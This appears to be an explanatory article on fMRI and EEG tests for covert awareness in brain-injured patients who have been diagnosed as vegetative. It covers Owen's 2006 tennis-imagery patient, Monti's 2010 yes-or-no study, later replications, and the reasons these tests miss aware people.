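# Owen and Monti's fMRI mental-imagery tests for covert awareness, and their critics

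## How the imagery test works, and the 2006 patient

Researchers use the mental-imagery test to look for awareness in people who neither speak nor move on request after a severe brain injury. The person lies in a brain scanner and hears an instruction to imagine something, usually playing tennis or walking through the rooms of their home. If the brain areas normally involved in imagining these things become active after the instruction, and quieten when the person is told to rest, the researchers conclude that the person heard the instruction, understood it and chose to comply. Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist then at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, published the first such result in 2006 with British and Belgian colleagues. Their patient was a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. Four years later, Martin Monti, Owen and others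 gave the test to 54 patients and used it to get yes-or-no answers from one of them.

### The diagnoses and how doctors make them

People in a coma do not open their eyes. Coma rarely lasts more than a few weeks. Some patients regain consciousness, some die, and some open their eyes but give no other sign that they are conscious, a condition doctors call the vegetative state. In *Eyes Open, Brain Shut* (2007), the Liège neurologist Steven Laureys describes it as a separation of wakefulness and awareness, which normally go together. The patients sleep and wake, and they can usually breathe without a machine. They may grind their teeth, cry, smile, grunt or grasp a hand, all by reflex. Doctors also call the condition unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which means only that the patient is awake and does not respond, and leaves open whether the patient is aware.

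Patients in the minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* (2022) gives examples such as moving a finger or blinking when asked, saying something intelligible, reaching for an object, or smiling at a remark. The behaviour has to recur or last long enough, and be complex enough, for an examiner to rule out a reflex. Clinicians add "plus" for patients who follow commands or speak intelligibly, and "minus" for those whose signs are simpler, such as following a moving object with the eyes. Criteria for the minimally conscious state date only from 2002, while those for the vegetative state date from 1972.

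The standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, depends almost entirely on movement. The examiner asks four times for a simple act that the patient is physically able to perform, such as looking at a cup or moving a hand. A patient who responds to the same command three times out of four is no longer classed as vegetative. Other parts of the scale, which cover vision, speech and the use of objects, also require the patient to look, reach or make a sound, so a fully aware person with no control over any muscle would be classed as vegetative.

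*How should functional imaging of patients with disorders of consciousness contribute...* (Laureys, Giacino and colleagues, 2006), a review that Owen co-wrote, calls movement "often an unreliable proxy for consciousness". Examiners can mistake a reflex for a deliberate movement, or a deliberate movement for a reflex. Alertness also fluctuates in these patients, so someone who shows a sign of awareness at one examination may show none at the next. The review puts the rate of misdiagnosis in the vegetative state at 15 to 43 per cent. Owen and Monti usually cite about 40 per cent.

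The top of the range goes back to Keith Andrews and colleagues, who in 1996 described 40 patients who had arrived at a London rehabilitation unit with a diagnosis of vegetative state. The staff concluded that 17 of them were aware, and most of the 17 could communicate by pointing with their eyes or pressing a buzzer. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues compared the consensus of clinical teams with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Of 44 patients whom the teams considered vegetative, 18 (41 per cent) met the criteria for the minimally conscious state. Better bedside examination revealed the errors in both studies. These patients could move a little, but nobody had noticed or known what to look for. The 40 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how many people are aware but show no outward sign of it, which is the group that needs a scanner. It is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis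 of vegetative state, and to examine a patient carefully and repeatedly before drawing conclusions from a scan.

### Why a response to speech was not enough

The imagery test came after some years of simpler experiments. *An adventure of life and science*, the Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan's 2017 review of Owen's memoir *Into the Grey Zone*, traces them to the late 1990s, when Owen and his colleagues scanned apparently vegetative patients while showing them familiar faces or playing them words. Some patients' brains responded much as healthy brains do. The group then tested patients in stages, from plain sounds to speech to the meaning of sentences, to find out how far each patient's processing went.

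But a brain may do any of this automatically. Healthy people take in speech, and even some of its meaning, without being aware of doing so. Owen's team pointed to research on priming (the effect of an earlier stimulus, often unnoticed, on a later response) and to studies of learning during sleep and anaesthesia. A normal response to a sentence shows that the patient's brain can still process sentences, but not that the patient is aware of hearing them, and playing harder sentences would not settle that question.

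Owen later told Western News that the solution was to get the patient to do something that "can't be an automatic reflex". The model was the doctor's request to squeeze a hand. The word "squeeze" doesn't make a hand close by itself, so a patient who squeezes each time they are asked has followed a command. The team wanted a purely mental equivalent, and it had to go on for some time, because a single word can set off a brief response on its own. When his result came out, Owen told Hopkin (2006), in *Thoughts of woman in 'waking coma' revealed*, that the word "tennis" produces a response of just a few seconds. Activity that lasts half a minute and stops when the patient is told to rest is harder to attribute to the word alone.

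### Choosing tennis and the house

Many mental acts would meet that description, but most would be useless in practice because they do not produce a clear enough signal in one person within a few minutes. Brain-imaging studies ordinarily average results over a group, but a diagnostic test has to work on the one person in the scanner.

In *When Thoughts Become Action*, Boly, Coleman and colleagues (2007) looked for imagery tasks that produced robust activity from one individual to the next. Owen and Laureys were among the co-authors, and the paper was part of the same programme of work as the report on the patient, though it appeared later. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 12 healthy volunteers. The first two tested four kinds of imagery: playing tennis, moving around one's own house, imagining a familiar song, and picturing familiar faces. Tennis and the house produced the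 most robust activity across individuals. In the third experiment, volunteers did these two tasks, and the researchers analysed the scans using criteria fixed beforehand, without knowing which periods belonged to which task. They correctly distinguished the two tasks from each other and from rest in every volunteer.

Twelve out of twelve is a good result, but the sample is small. If one healthy person in five failed the test, all twelve volunteers would still pass about 7% of the time, and healthy people do sometimes fail it. The volunteers were also young, with intact brains. They could stay awake, remember an instruction and keep at a dull task for minutes, abilities that a brain injury can take away even from a patient who is aware. The experiment established that the tasks produce a readable signal in people who can do them well, but not how often that signal would appear in aware patients.

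### From a spoken instruction to a scan result

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in one part of the brain work harder, more fresh blood flows there, and the extra oxygen raises the magnetic signal from that spot, as InformIT's *Life, Death, and the Middle Ground*, a book excerpt for general readers, explains. The signal peaks about five seconds after the nerve cells become active. The change is small, often around one per cent, and breathing, pulse, head movement and the scanner itself add a good deal of noise, so a single moment of imagined tennis would be undetectable.

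For that reason the test uses long, repeated blocks. Before the scan, the researchers explain that the person should imagine either swinging an arm to hit the ball back and forth or going from room to room and picturing the furniture. During the scan, a voice over the intercom tells the person to begin. Thirty seconds later it tells them to relax, and thirty seconds after that to begin again. Five rounds take five minutes. A scanner that records the whole brain every two seconds takes 150 pictures in that time, 75 during imagery and 75 during rest.

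The software divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and asks the same question of each: did the signal here rise and fall with the instructions? In its simplest form the calculation fits this equation to the 150 measurements from one voxel:

signal = baseline + b × task + noise

Here "task" is 1 during imagery and 0 during rest, with the edges delayed and smoothed to allow for the blood's slow response, so b is roughly the average signal during imagery minus the average during rest. Dividing b by its standard error gives the statistic t. A large t means that noise alone would rarely produce such a difference.

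The software repeats this calculation for every voxel in the brain, so some voxels will pass the threshold by chance. With 50,000 voxels and the usual threshold of one chance in twenty, about 2,500 would seem active in a person who did nothing. Researchers therefore correct for multiple comparisons by tightening the threshold until the chance of even one false voxel anywhere is small, or at least until false voxels make up only a small share of those that pass. The crudest correction divides the threshold by the number of voxels, which here gives one chance in a million. Most studies use less strict methods that account for the similarity between neighbouring voxels, and many search only regions named in advance, which reduces the number of comparisons.

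The location of the activity also matters. Imagining a complex movement engages the supplementary motor area, a strip on the brain's midline that helps prepare movements. Imagining a walk through a house engages the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places whether people see or imagine them. It also engages the posterior parietal cortex, which deals with spatial layout, and the lateral premotor cortex. The test uses both tasks to help distinguish imagery from general arousal. A patient who merely became more alert whenever the voice spoke might show a difference between the imagery and rest periods, but that difference should look much the same for both instructions. General arousal is much less likely to produce a different pattern for each instruction, with activity in the regions expected for that instruction.

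The equation still has a weakness because it compares averages. A strong burst in the first few seconds of every block would also raise the average for imagery. To distinguish such a burst from an effort that lasts half a minute, researchers have to look at how the signal changes during the block.

### The patient

In July 2005 two cars hit a 23-year-old woman as she crossed a busy road near Cambridge. Owen calls her Carol in the memoir extract that accompanies Duncan's review. A hospital scan showed brain swelling and substantial damage to the frontal lobes, and surgeons removed part of her skull to relieve the pressure. Five months later she slept and woke in normal cycles, but her open eyes did not fix on anything or follow people around the room. Experienced neurologists had tested her repeatedly and found she met all the criteria for the vegetative state. Owen's team had no special reason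 to expect anything of her. By his account, she was just the next patient in line who could safely be scanned.

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006) reported the woman's results in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, a one-page paper in *Science*. They first played her sentences such as "There was milk and sugar in his coffee" and, for comparison, noise with matching acoustic properties. The sentences produced additional activity in the temporal lobes on both sides, as they do in healthy listeners. Some sentences contained ambiguous words, such as "The creak came from a beam in the ceiling", where a listener has to work out that the creak is a sound and the beam a piece of timber. These also produced activity in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, again as in healthy people. Her brain was therefore doing some of the processing needed to work out meanings, but the team reasoned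 that this did not yet show awareness.

When the researchers then asked her to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area. When they asked her to imagine visiting the rooms of her house, starting from the front door, activity rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, the posterior parietal cortex and the lateral premotor cortex. The results were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and she produced them without practice. The supplementary motor area lies in the frontal lobes, which the accident had badly damaged, so a clear response there was far from certain.

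The team compared her with 12 healthy volunteers who had done the same tasks and judged her responses indistinguishable from theirs. That comparison made the headlines ("you cannot tell which is the patient's", Owen said of the scans), but the more important evidence is that two instructions led to two different patterns, in the places the researchers expected and at the times they asked for them. Comparing one patient with a dozen volunteers could reveal only a large departure from normal, and she could have been following the instructions even if her response had been weaker or in a somewhat different place.

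The paper concluded that she had understood the commands and answered them with her brain activity instead of with speech or movement. It described her decision to cooperate as an act of intention, and said this confirmed "beyond any doubt" that she was aware of herself and her surroundings. That last claim goes further than the first. Picturing one's own house on request takes language, memory and some persistence, but the tasks did not test what she knew of the hospital, the accident or her own condition. One neuroscientist told Hopkin in the week of publication that the result was "overclaimed", and formal objections followed in *Science* within months.

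Later clinical writing is more guarded. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, presents her scan as a case of cognitive motor dissociation, the current term for when patients follow commands on fMRI or EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) but show no sign of doing so at the bedside. The diagnosis alone doesn't establish how much a patient experiences.

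### What happened to her afterwards

Accounts of her later condition do not quite agree. According to InformIT, she was minimally conscious six months after the scan, about a year after the accident, because she could intermittently follow a mirror to one side. That would be mid-2006, but in September of that year Hopkin reported no change in her condition since the scan.

The sign was slight, which may explain the disagreement. Following something with the eyes is often among the first signs that a patient is leaving the vegetative state, as *A twitch of consciousness* notes, but doctors had no agreed way of testing for it. In one comparison, 11 of 38 minimally conscious patients followed a mirror but neither a person nor an ordinary object, so an examiner who walked past her bed could have missed what one with a mirror found. But Laureys allows that patients in the vegetative state may,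 in rare cases, briefly follow a moving object too.

Her later improvement, if that is what it was, does not confirm that the scan detected awareness. Owen put her chance of recovery at about 20 per cent, because her injury was traumatic and only five months old when he tested her. Some patients like her improve in the second six months after injury, whether or not they were aware in the first six. Her response to the mirror is consistent with the scan having detected awareness before her behaviour showed it, but equally consistent with her having regained some awareness in the months after the scan.

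The 2006 patient died in 2011 of complications of her injury. Neither the researchers nor her doctors ever told her family that the scan had been positive. When Owen's group applied for ethical approval, they had not considered that they might find a conscious patient, and their protocol did not provide for telling anyone. The decision fell to the physician in charge, who judged that sharing the result would not benefit the patient clinically. Owen disagreed but had no authority over her care.

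The same protocol allowed the team to look for awareness but not to try a conversation, so nobody asked her a question in the scanner. After she went back to her home town, Owen never saw her again. He told Hopkin in 2006 that a set of yes-or-no questions was "obviously the next thing to do", though it was too early to say whether it would work.

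## From following a command to answering yes or no

The 2006 result came from a single patient, so it could not show how many others might do the same, and nobody had yet tried to use the method to get answers from a patient. Monti, Owen, Laureys and their colleagues then gave the imagery test to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, and published the results as *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). Five patients responded, and one of them went on to answer yes-or-no questions.

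### Who responded

Of the 54 patients, 23 had a diagnosis of vegetative state and 31 of minimally conscious state when they entered the study. Researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis in one scan and walking through their home or the streets of a familiar city in another. In five patients, activity in the supplementary motor area rose during the tennis periods. In four of those five, activity in the parahippocampal gyrus also rose during the walking periods. The activity lasted through each 30-second period.

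Four of the five patients who responded came from the vegetative group (17 per cent of it) and one from the minimally conscious group (3 per cent). If the test picked out all aware patients, the minimally conscious group would have the higher proportion, because everyone in it had already shown some awareness at the bedside. All five had traumatic injuries, and no patient with another kind of injury, such as damage from a lack of oxygen, responded. One possible reason is that trauma can cut the connections needed for movement while sparing much of the cortex, whereas a lack of oxygen tends to damage the cortex widely.

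The positive scans prompted the researchers to examine the five patients again at the bedside. Of the four admitted as vegetative, two now showed signs of awareness and two still showed none. A more careful examination at the outset might have found those signs in the first two. Only the other two resembled the 2006 patient, with a positive scan and no voluntary behaviour that an examiner could find.

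Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo (2015), in *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness*, estimate that around 20 per cent of vegetative patients may be able to follow commands in this way, citing the 2010 study and one that used EEG. That is close to the 2010 study's four in 23. Counting only the two who still seemed vegetative on retesting gives 9 per cent, and with so few patients the true proportion could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 to 28 per cent. The 54 patients were also those whom two specialist centres happened to be able to scan, not a random sample of people with these diagnoses.

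### How a scan becomes an answer

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a man has any brothers. He first does two localizer scans, imagining tennis in one and the walk in the other. Because the researchers told him what to imagine, they know which imagery each scan represents and can use the two scans as templates. They then ask the question and tell him to imagine tennis for yes and the walk for no.

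The answer scan runs like the two localizer scans before it, except for the cue. In the localizer scans, a voice says "tennis" or "navigation" at the start of each imagery period. In the answer scan, it says only "answer", whichever reply the man wants to give. Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* reports that some critics had attributed the 2006 patient's brain activity to an automatic effect of hearing certain words. The new cue addresses that objection, because the word "answer" cannot by itself produce tennis activity after one question and navigation activity after another. The researchers also chose questions whose correct answers they did not know when they read the scans, so their expectations could not influence how they read an unclear result.

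To read the scan, they measured activity in the two target regions and calculated how closely it matched each template. In simplified form, each scan gives two numbers, the first for the supplementary motor area and the second for the parahippocampal gyrus. Take some invented values:

- tennis template: (1.0, 0.1)
- walking template: (0.2, 0.8)
- answer scan: (0.8, 0.2)

The answer scan is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, from the tennis template and √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, from the walking template. One measure of its relative similarity to tennis is 0.85 ÷ (0.22 + 0.85), or 79 per cent, so the researchers would read the answer as yes. Using the man's own templates helps because an injured brain may respond weakly in one region, or in a slightly unusual place, but still respond the same way each time.

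One of the templates is always nearer, however, even when the person has done nothing. A patient who fell asleep might produce (0.05, 0.05), which is 0.76 from the walking template and 0.95 from the tennis template, and a careless reader would record that as a no. The researchers therefore have to check that there was enough activity to interpret before they compare it with the templates.

Owen and Monti's team tried the procedure on 16 healthy volunteers, asking each three yes-or-no questions, and decoded all 48 answers correctly. Each answer took about five minutes, but the method was very accurate in people who could do the tasks.

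### Patient 23

The researchers tried this with only one patient, number 23 in their series, a young man who had been in a road accident about five years earlier. They asked him six questions about his life, including "Is your father's name Alexander?" (Medical Xpress, 2010). For five of the questions, his brain activity closely matched his template for the correct answer. On the sixth, there was almost no activity in either region, so they could not decode a reply. He may have been asleep or tired, or he may have chosen not to answer.

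Someone guessing would get all five answers right about 3 per cent of the time. Taken alone, the score is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 55 per cent, which would be useless for conversation. But the score leaves out the fact that this man produced a clear tennis or walking pattern five times, which a patient who was doing nothing would rarely do. His five correct answers are good evidence that he understood those questions and remembered which kind of imagery stood for which reply, but much weaker evidence of how reliably he could have answered a hundred more.

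He had entered the study with a diagnosis of vegetative state, and Scientific American called him a vegetative patient, but when doctors retested him around the time of the scan, he met the criteria for the minimally conscious state. His case therefore does not show that a person with no outward sign of awareness can answer questions. He could, however, do much more in the scanner than at the bedside, where nobody managed to establish any communication with him even after the scan had shown that he could answer.

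### Why following a command may not be enough

By 2015, on Osborne and colleagues' count, researchers had reported covert command-following in 68 unresponsive patients, half of them through motor imagery and half through attention tasks or attempted movements. Only three patients with disorders of consciousness had answered questions accurately in a scanner. A fourth had given answers that researchers could read but that were wrong. Many of the 68 were never asked a question, so three in 68 is not a success rate, but the gap is still large. There is a similar gap at the bedside. In one group of 52 minimally conscious patients, a third followed commands, but only 19 per cent communicated at all, and they did so inaccurately.

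One explanation is that answering requires a choice. Someone told to imagine tennis only has to follow the instruction, but someone told to "answer" has to choose one of two actions and then keep to it. Osborne and colleagues looked for drawbacks of this extra step in 15 healthy volunteers. The volunteers slid their right forearm forward and back or lifted and lowered it, either physically or in their imagination. In some blocks a voice named each movement, while in others it said only "go" and the volunteers made up their own sequence.

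Choosing a movement produced more activity than following a command in several frontal areas, including one just in front of the supplementary motor area, and in part of the right parietal lobe. The difference was similar for real and imagined movements. A patient might therefore have enough working cortex to imagine a movement on request but too little to choose between two, which would limit communication by hand or eye as much as by scanner.

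The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, because no patients took part. Making up a sequence of arm movements also differs from answering a question. The volunteers could choose any movements but had to keep track of the sequence, and the researchers think some of the extra frontal activity reflects that effort. A person answering a question has to recall a fact and then convert it into the agreed imagery, with no free choice of movement. Failure at any of these steps, or weak imagery, would look the same on the scan. The researchers excluded two of their 15 volunteers because the supplementary motor area showed no significant activity, although both said they had imagined the movements.

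### Listening for a word, and watching a film

Lorina Naci, a postdoctoral researcher with Owen after he moved to Western University in Canada, tried a task that was easier for patients. In their 2013 study in *JAMA Neurology*, she and Owen had patients listen to the words "yes" and "no" mixed in with other words. To answer a question, the patient counted each time the word for their answer came up and ignored the other. The patient heard both words either way, but attention strengthened the brain's response to the chosen one, and the researchers read the answer from that difference. Patients no longer had to remember that imagining tennis meant yes.

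Three patients took part, two diagnosed as minimally conscious and one as vegetative. All three could direct their attention as the researchers asked, and two answered questions correctly, including the patient diagnosed as vegetative, who had been unresponsive for 12 years. The questions included "Are you in a hospital?", according to Western News (2013). This question is more informative than one about his father's name, which a patient can remember from before the accident, because knowing that he is in a hospital requires some grasp of his present surroundings. The study was very small, and a correct reply to one yes-or-no question can easily be luck, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it will.

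A year later Naci, Owen and two colleagues described a method that did not require following instructions. They showed healthy volunteers a shortened version of *Bang! You're Dead*, an Alfred Hitchcock television drama in which a small boy carries a loaded revolver that he thinks is a toy. People who follow the plot grow tense at the same moments, and the volunteers' brain activity rose and fell together in frontal and parietal regions that support planning and attention. Other volunteers either rated the suspense during the film or did a second task while watching, which measured how much attention the film took up. Both measures correlated with the shared frontal and parietal activity.

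The researchers then showed the film to two unresponsive patients and compared each with the healthy group. In one, a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years, frontal and parietal activity followed a similar course to the healthy group's. The natural interpretation is that he was following the story, but this assumes that activity in these regions means the same in an injured brain as in a healthy one. An advantage of the method is that a patient who cannot hold an instruction in mind, or sees no reason to cooperate, may still get caught up in a film. But the patient must see and hear well enough to follow the plot, and researchers cannot use the method to ask questions because it gives the patient no way to choose a reply.

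### Pain, and decisions about treatment

The researchers needed to check the replies, so most of the questions in these studies were ones a relative could have answered. But doctors and families want to ask about things that only the patient knows. In 2012 a BBC documentary showed Owen's team asking Scott Routley, a Canadian who had had a diagnosis of vegetative state for 12 years, whether he was in pain. He was in the scanner, and the team read his answer as no.

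An answer like that could change a patient's care, and the harm from a mistake is fairly easy to limit. If the reply is yes, doctors can look for a cause and treat it. If it is no, they can keep watching for signs of distress. They also don't need to wait for a scan before giving pain relief. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* recommends that patients who seem unconscious receive the same pain relief and sedation during invasive procedures as patients who are awake and can complain, on the grounds that 15 to 40 per cent of unresponsive patients might be conscious.

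Questions about whether to continue treatment are much harder. Monti and Laureys told Medical Xpress that it was unclear whether such patients had the mental capacity to say, for instance, whether they wished to go on living. In England and Wales, someone making a medical decision must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. A patient who gives his father's name correctly has shown that he can communicate a choice, understand short sentences and recall some old memories, but not that he understands his prognosis or can compare one future with another. Because he can answer only yes or no, he can't ask what the doctors mean or tell them that his answer depends on something they haven't mentioned.

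Repeating the question would help guard against misread scans. Suppose the researchers read each scan correctly nine times in ten. If they ask twice, swapping the imagery for yes and no the second time, and get the same reply, the chance that they have read it correctly is about 99 per cent, provided that errors on the two scans are independent. But a patient who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, and the two replies will still agree. To establish capacity, someone would have to test the patient's understanding with many more questions, each taking about five minutes to answer, and do so on different days because alertness fluctuates. Some of these patients may well have capacity but be unable to prove it by such a slow and limited method.

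### Controlling a tone in intensive care

In 2010 Laureys already thought fMRI impractical for routine communication, and Medical Xpress reported that he was working on a cheaper, portable method based on brain waves. Intensive-care units already record brain waves every day with EEG. Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University in New York has turned EEG into a brain-computer interface, which converts brain signals into commands for a computer. The study appeared in the journal *Brain* in October 2026, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced the results that month in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026).

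The patient hears a series of beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asks for a change in their frequency. To do this, the patient tries to open and close a hand. The hand does not move, but the attempt alters the EEG, which a bedside computer analyses in real time to adjust the beeps. The voice encourages the patient when the frequency shifts and congratulates them when it reaches the target. The Columbia patients could therefore hear the effect of an attempt and try something else. The imagery test gives no such feedback, so Patient 23 never learned during a scan whether his imagery was working.

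The university's release, reprinted by Healthcare in Europe as *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), reports that about one in three of 41 patients, all unresponsive after a recent brain injury, gained control of the tone after brief training. Lenz (2026), in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, puts the number at 13 and adds that these patients later recovered consciousness and independence more often than the rest. They gained this control within days of their injuries, whereas Patient 23 answered his questions years after his.

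The 13 included every patient in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation. If there were others among them, the feedback may have helped people whom that examination missed, or the tone may sometimes have moved the right way by chance, since brain signals drift whether or not anyone is trying to change them. In an earlier trial of the system, Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting*, found that five of 14 conscious intensive-care patients could control the tone and that none of four unconscious patients could. This gives some reassurance about chance, but four patients is a small sample for ruling out false positives. The system also misses many people who are aware, since nine of the conscious patients could not control the tone.

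Controlling the tone is closer to following a command than to answering a question. The voice sets the target, so the patient doesn't have to decide anything or recall a fact, and the researchers know in advance what a success should sound like. Lenz notes that the system does not yet allow real conversation. To get answers, Claassen's group would have to let the patient choose the direction, for example faster beeps for yes and slower for no, and start with questions whose answers a relative could check.

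## How often the test misses people, and whether it replicates

Healthy people can fail the imagery test too. Boly's team told the two tasks apart in all 12 of its volunteers in 2007, but later results were less consistent. In *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness*, Fernández-Espejo, Norton and Owen (2014) scanned 14 volunteers twice, once in a research scanner with a magnetic field of 3 tesla and once in an ordinary hospital scanner at 1.5 tesla. They concluded that hospitals could run the test on equipment they already had. Their results for each volunteer also show how often healthy, cooperative people fail.

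In the research scanner, imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area in 12 of the 14 volunteers, but imagining the house activated the parahippocampal region in only seven. Monti and Owen used these two regions as their targets in 2010, so a researcher who required activation in both would have failed half of the volunteers.

### How the choice of region and threshold changes who passes

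The researchers looked at four regions for tennis and six for the house. The number of volunteers who pass at 3 tesla depends heavily on which of them count:

| Rule | Volunteers who pass |
|---|---|
| Tennis: supplementary motor area | 12 of 14 |
| Tennis: all four regions | 6 of 14 |
| House: parahippocampal region | 7 of 14 |
| House: precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) | 12 of 14 |
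| House: any of the six regions | 14 of 14 |
| House: all six regions | 6 of 14 |

Fernández-Espejo and her co-authors favour a flexible rule for patients, because an injury may have destroyed one of the regions or changed how the brain does the task. They describe a vegetative patient who did not activate the parahippocampal region but consistently activated an area where the occipital and parietal lobes meet. Researchers used activity there and in the supplementary motor area to read his answers to yes-or-no questions.

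A flexible rule also makes it more likely that a patient who is doing nothing will pass. If each of six regions has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and false alarms in different regions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. Activity in neighbouring regions tends to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the region from one scan and testing it on another. The patient with the unusual response produced it on several occasions, so a false alarm is unlikely.

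The threshold depends on how much of the brain the researchers search. Under the crude correction described earlier, a voxel needs a t of about 3.2 to pass in a search of 60 voxels, and about 5 in a search of 50,000. Someone whose strongest response has a t of 4 would therefore pass the first analysis and fail the second on the same scan.

Results also varied between sessions. One volunteer activated all four tennis regions in the hospital scanner and none in the research scanner, while another activated three in the research scanner and none in the hospital. The house task detected more volunteers with extra scanning. At 1.5 tesla, ten of the 14 volunteers activated the precuneus in the first run, and all 14 did when the researchers analysed two runs together. Fernández-Espejo and colleagues concluded that a negative scan gives no information about whether a patient is aware, and that patients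 need repeated testing.

### Patients who follow commands at the bedside

Patients who obey commands at the bedside are a harder test of the method because their brains are injured. An examiner has just seen them follow an instruction, so a negative scan is probably a miss.

*Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* (Bodien, Giacino and Edlow, 2017) compared imagining playing tennis with a simpler task, imagining squeezing the right hand. The study scanned ten healthy volunteers and ten patients in Boston with severe traumatic brain injuries, six of whom were still in the acute phase. Nine volunteers passed the tennis test, but only two patients did, and it missed all three patients who followed commands at the bedside. Fewer volunteers passed the hand test (seven), but more patients did (three), including two of the three who followed commands.

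A result of none out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 71 per cent. The hand task might also suit these patients better. People in intensive care hear "squeeze my hand" many times a day, whereas some have never held a tennis racket. The patients may also have actually squeezed their hands, since nobody recorded their hand movements. The tennis task always came second, when they may have been more tired. Sedation looks a less likely explanation, because four of the five sedated patients passed one of the two tasks, compared with one of the five who were not sedated.

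Neither Owen nor Monti took part in this study, so its two positive tennis scans are a small independent replication of the 2006 finding. One of these patients was vegetative, and the other was minimally conscious without command-following. But neither passed the hand task, which is odd because someone who can imagine playing tennis for 24 seconds at a time should also be able to imagine a hand squeeze. They may have lost concentration during the hand task, or one of the tennis results may be a false positive. Four of the ten volunteers also passed only one of the tasks.

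### The six-centre study

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of covert command-following so far. It pools results from six centres, which examined 353 adults with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and tested them with fMRI, EEG or both between 2006 and 2023. Of the 241 patients with no observable command-following, 60 (25 per cent) responded to commands on at least one method. Of the 112 who did follow commands or communicate at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) responded, so the tests missed more than 60 per cent of the people in whom the researchers most expected a response.

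The rates differ a good deal by method:

| Method | No observable command-following | Observable command-following |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

Patients who had both tests had two chances, because they needed to pass only one. That cannot fully explain their 46 per cent pass rate, because the rates for fMRI alone and EEG alone add up to only 31 per cent. These patients must have differed from the rest, or their centres must have used more sensitive methods.

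The 60 responders are also a broader group than the patients for whom Owen designed the test, because more than half were minimally conscious and had already shown some awareness at the bedside. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 of 140 (20 per cent) responded, close to the rate in 2010, when four of 23 vegetative patients did. As in 2010, responses were more common after trauma (36 per cent) than after cardiac arrest or another loss of oxygen (9 per cent). All the responders in 2010 had traumatic injuries, but 21 of the 60 in the larger sample did not, so patients with other injuries can respond too.

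This is good evidence that covert command-following extends beyond a few patients in Cambridge and Liège. The 25 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of how common it is. Rates at the six centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The centres set different tasks, including tennis, opening and closing a hand, and picking out sounds or pictures, and analysed them in different ways. The patients were a convenience sample of those the centres could recruit and test, and those with long-standing injuries had survived long enough to reach a research hospital. The researchers also used each patient's best performance on each method, and could not say how many poorer results they had left out.

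The study is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because Owen and Laureys are among its co-authors and 232 of the 353 patients had already taken part in earlier studies. Its results pool many tasks, so they can't confirm that tennis imagery in particular is reliable.

More troubling, fMRI and EEG results agreed little more often than chance would predict. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.02 to 0.04. Some disagreement is inevitable if both tests miss many people. But if, for illustration, 40 per cent of patients could follow commands and each method independently detected 40 per cent of those, with no false positives, kappa would be about 0.29. A value near zero suggests that missed cases don't fully explain the disagreement. The two methods may depend on different abilities, or patients may have been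 alert for one and not the other. Some of the positive results may also be false.

*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a more recent pooled analysis by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, found broadly similar results. It combined 94 studies published up to September 2025, with 2,652 patients. Tasks that required patients to follow a command were positive in 22 per cent with fMRI and 36 per cent with EEG. Detection rates were lower in studies with stricter criteria and higher in those with more EEG sessions per patient. The higher rate with more sessions could be because repeated testing finds people whom a single session misses, or because it produces more false positives.

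### Why the test misses people

Some misses come from problems with the scan itself. Movement spoils the images, and a shunt or metal implant can distort them. The six-centre study left out 16 people whose recordings nobody could interpret, so in practice the test fails to give a useful result more often than the study's figures suggest.

Other misses depend on how alert the patient is at the time. *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) cites a study that estimated a chance of about 30 per cent, with a wide margin of error, of seeing signs of the minimally conscious state in patients diagnosed as vegetative if they were examined in the morning. If a scan has to be booked for the only free slot of the week, it may easily fall when the patient is less alert.

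The task also requires more memory and attention than raising a hand once when asked. Bodien and colleagues think this helps explain why so many patients who followed commands at the bedside tested negative, though nobody has proved it.

Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, causes a different kind of miss. A patient with severe aphasia may be aware of their surroundings but not understand the instruction "imagine playing tennis". A negative scan correctly indicates that the patient cannot follow the command, but it would be wrong to conclude that the patient is unaware. The same applies to a patient who has lost their hearing.

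Researchers also choose strict thresholds because they would rather miss an aware patient than mistake noise for a response and tell a family that the patient is aware. Every step that makes a false positive less likely rules out some real but weak responses.

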